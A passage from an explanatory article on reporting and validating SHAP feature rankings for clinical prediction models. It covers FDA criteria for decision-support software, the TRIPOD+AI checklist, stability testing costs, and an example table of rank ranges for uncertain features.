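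Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition of a medical device. The fourth is the most directly relevant to explanations, and requires that health professionals be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm and what data they used. The output should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs.

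None of these recommendations mentions feature attribution. A SHAP chart might help with one part of them, since FDA considers it useful for a professional to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it cannot replace the description of the data or the validation results. A chart could also hide a missing input. In the gestational diabetes model, a woman who never had a tolerance test is entered with a glucose of zero, and her chart would show a small contribution from glucose even though it was never measured.

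Adding a chart to an urgent alert does not take the software outside FDA's oversight. FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It also warns that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. FDA's examples of software that remains a device include a program that predicts in-hospital death from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. A mortality or deterioration model that triggers an alarm on the ward would be in much the same position, however well its feature rankings agreed.

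*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main reference for published research. It is a checklist for prediction models built with regression or machine learning, and all three people who wrote the 2021 critique also co-wrote it. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers following it should report how they handled and divided the data, dealt with rare outcomes, built and tuned the model, and measured its performance, along with its limitations and the availability of data and code. Zhang and colleagues note that it focuses on complete methods rather than on how to produce and test explanations. Researchers could follow it closely and still leave out the background rows and the number of coalitions used for their main figure.

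Zhang and colleagues propose stability tests, such as repeating the SHAP analysis over several random seeds or 1,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data). They would fail a model whose most influential features change rank substantially, but they set no numerical limit. With 17 features, default settings, 100 background rows and 50 patients, rerunning Kernel SHAP for all 1,000 samples would take about 10.4 billion network evaluations, or about 11 days at the speed Hwang and colleagues reported. Redrawing only the patients in the global average takes almost no computation, because their attributions already exist, but it does not measure the noise in those attributions. A few full reruns plus a bootstrap over patients would measure both that noise and the variation due to the choice of patients in a reasonable time.

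### What to report with a ranking

A reader who wants to judge or reproduce a ranking needs the following information, most of which fits in a short paragraph or a supplementary table:

- The output: log-odds or probability, and for which outcome. Papers should also state whether Kernel SHAP used a logit link.
- The background: how many rows, from which dataset, how the researchers chose them, and what share had the outcome. The average background prediction belongs here too.
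- The patients: how many the researchers explained, how they selected them, and whether the ranking is local or global.
- The features: how they encoded categories and missing values, and whether they combined columns before ranking.
- The budgets: coalitions per patient for Kernel SHAP, gradient draws per patient for Gradient SHAP, and any feature selection or smoothing.
- The software: the name and version of the library and the explainer, since defaults such as the ten-feature limit change between versions. "We used SHAP" is not enough.
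- The reruns: how many, what changed between them (the seed, the background or the trained network), and how far the attributions moved.
- The agreement: top-$k$ overlap, with $k$ chosen in advance, and sign agreement between the two methods, next to the same figures for reruns of each method. For local explanations, this includes the spread across patients.
- The unresolved ranks: every feature whose position depends on the method or on noise, with the reason.

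The last item changes the published figure most. Instead of numbering the features from first to last, the researchers can give each one the range of ranks that the evidence allows. For the five-feature patient whose attributions the two methods ordered differently, the result would look like this:

| Feature | Rank | Reason for any doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1–2 | The methods reverse it with pulmonary pressure by a wide margin |
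| Pulmonary pressure | 1–2 | The methods reverse it with lactate by a wide margin |
| Age | 3–4 | Its gap to bicarbonate is within the noise |
| Bicarbonate | 3–4 | Its gap to age is within the noise, and the methods disagree on its sign |
| Sodium | 5 | None |
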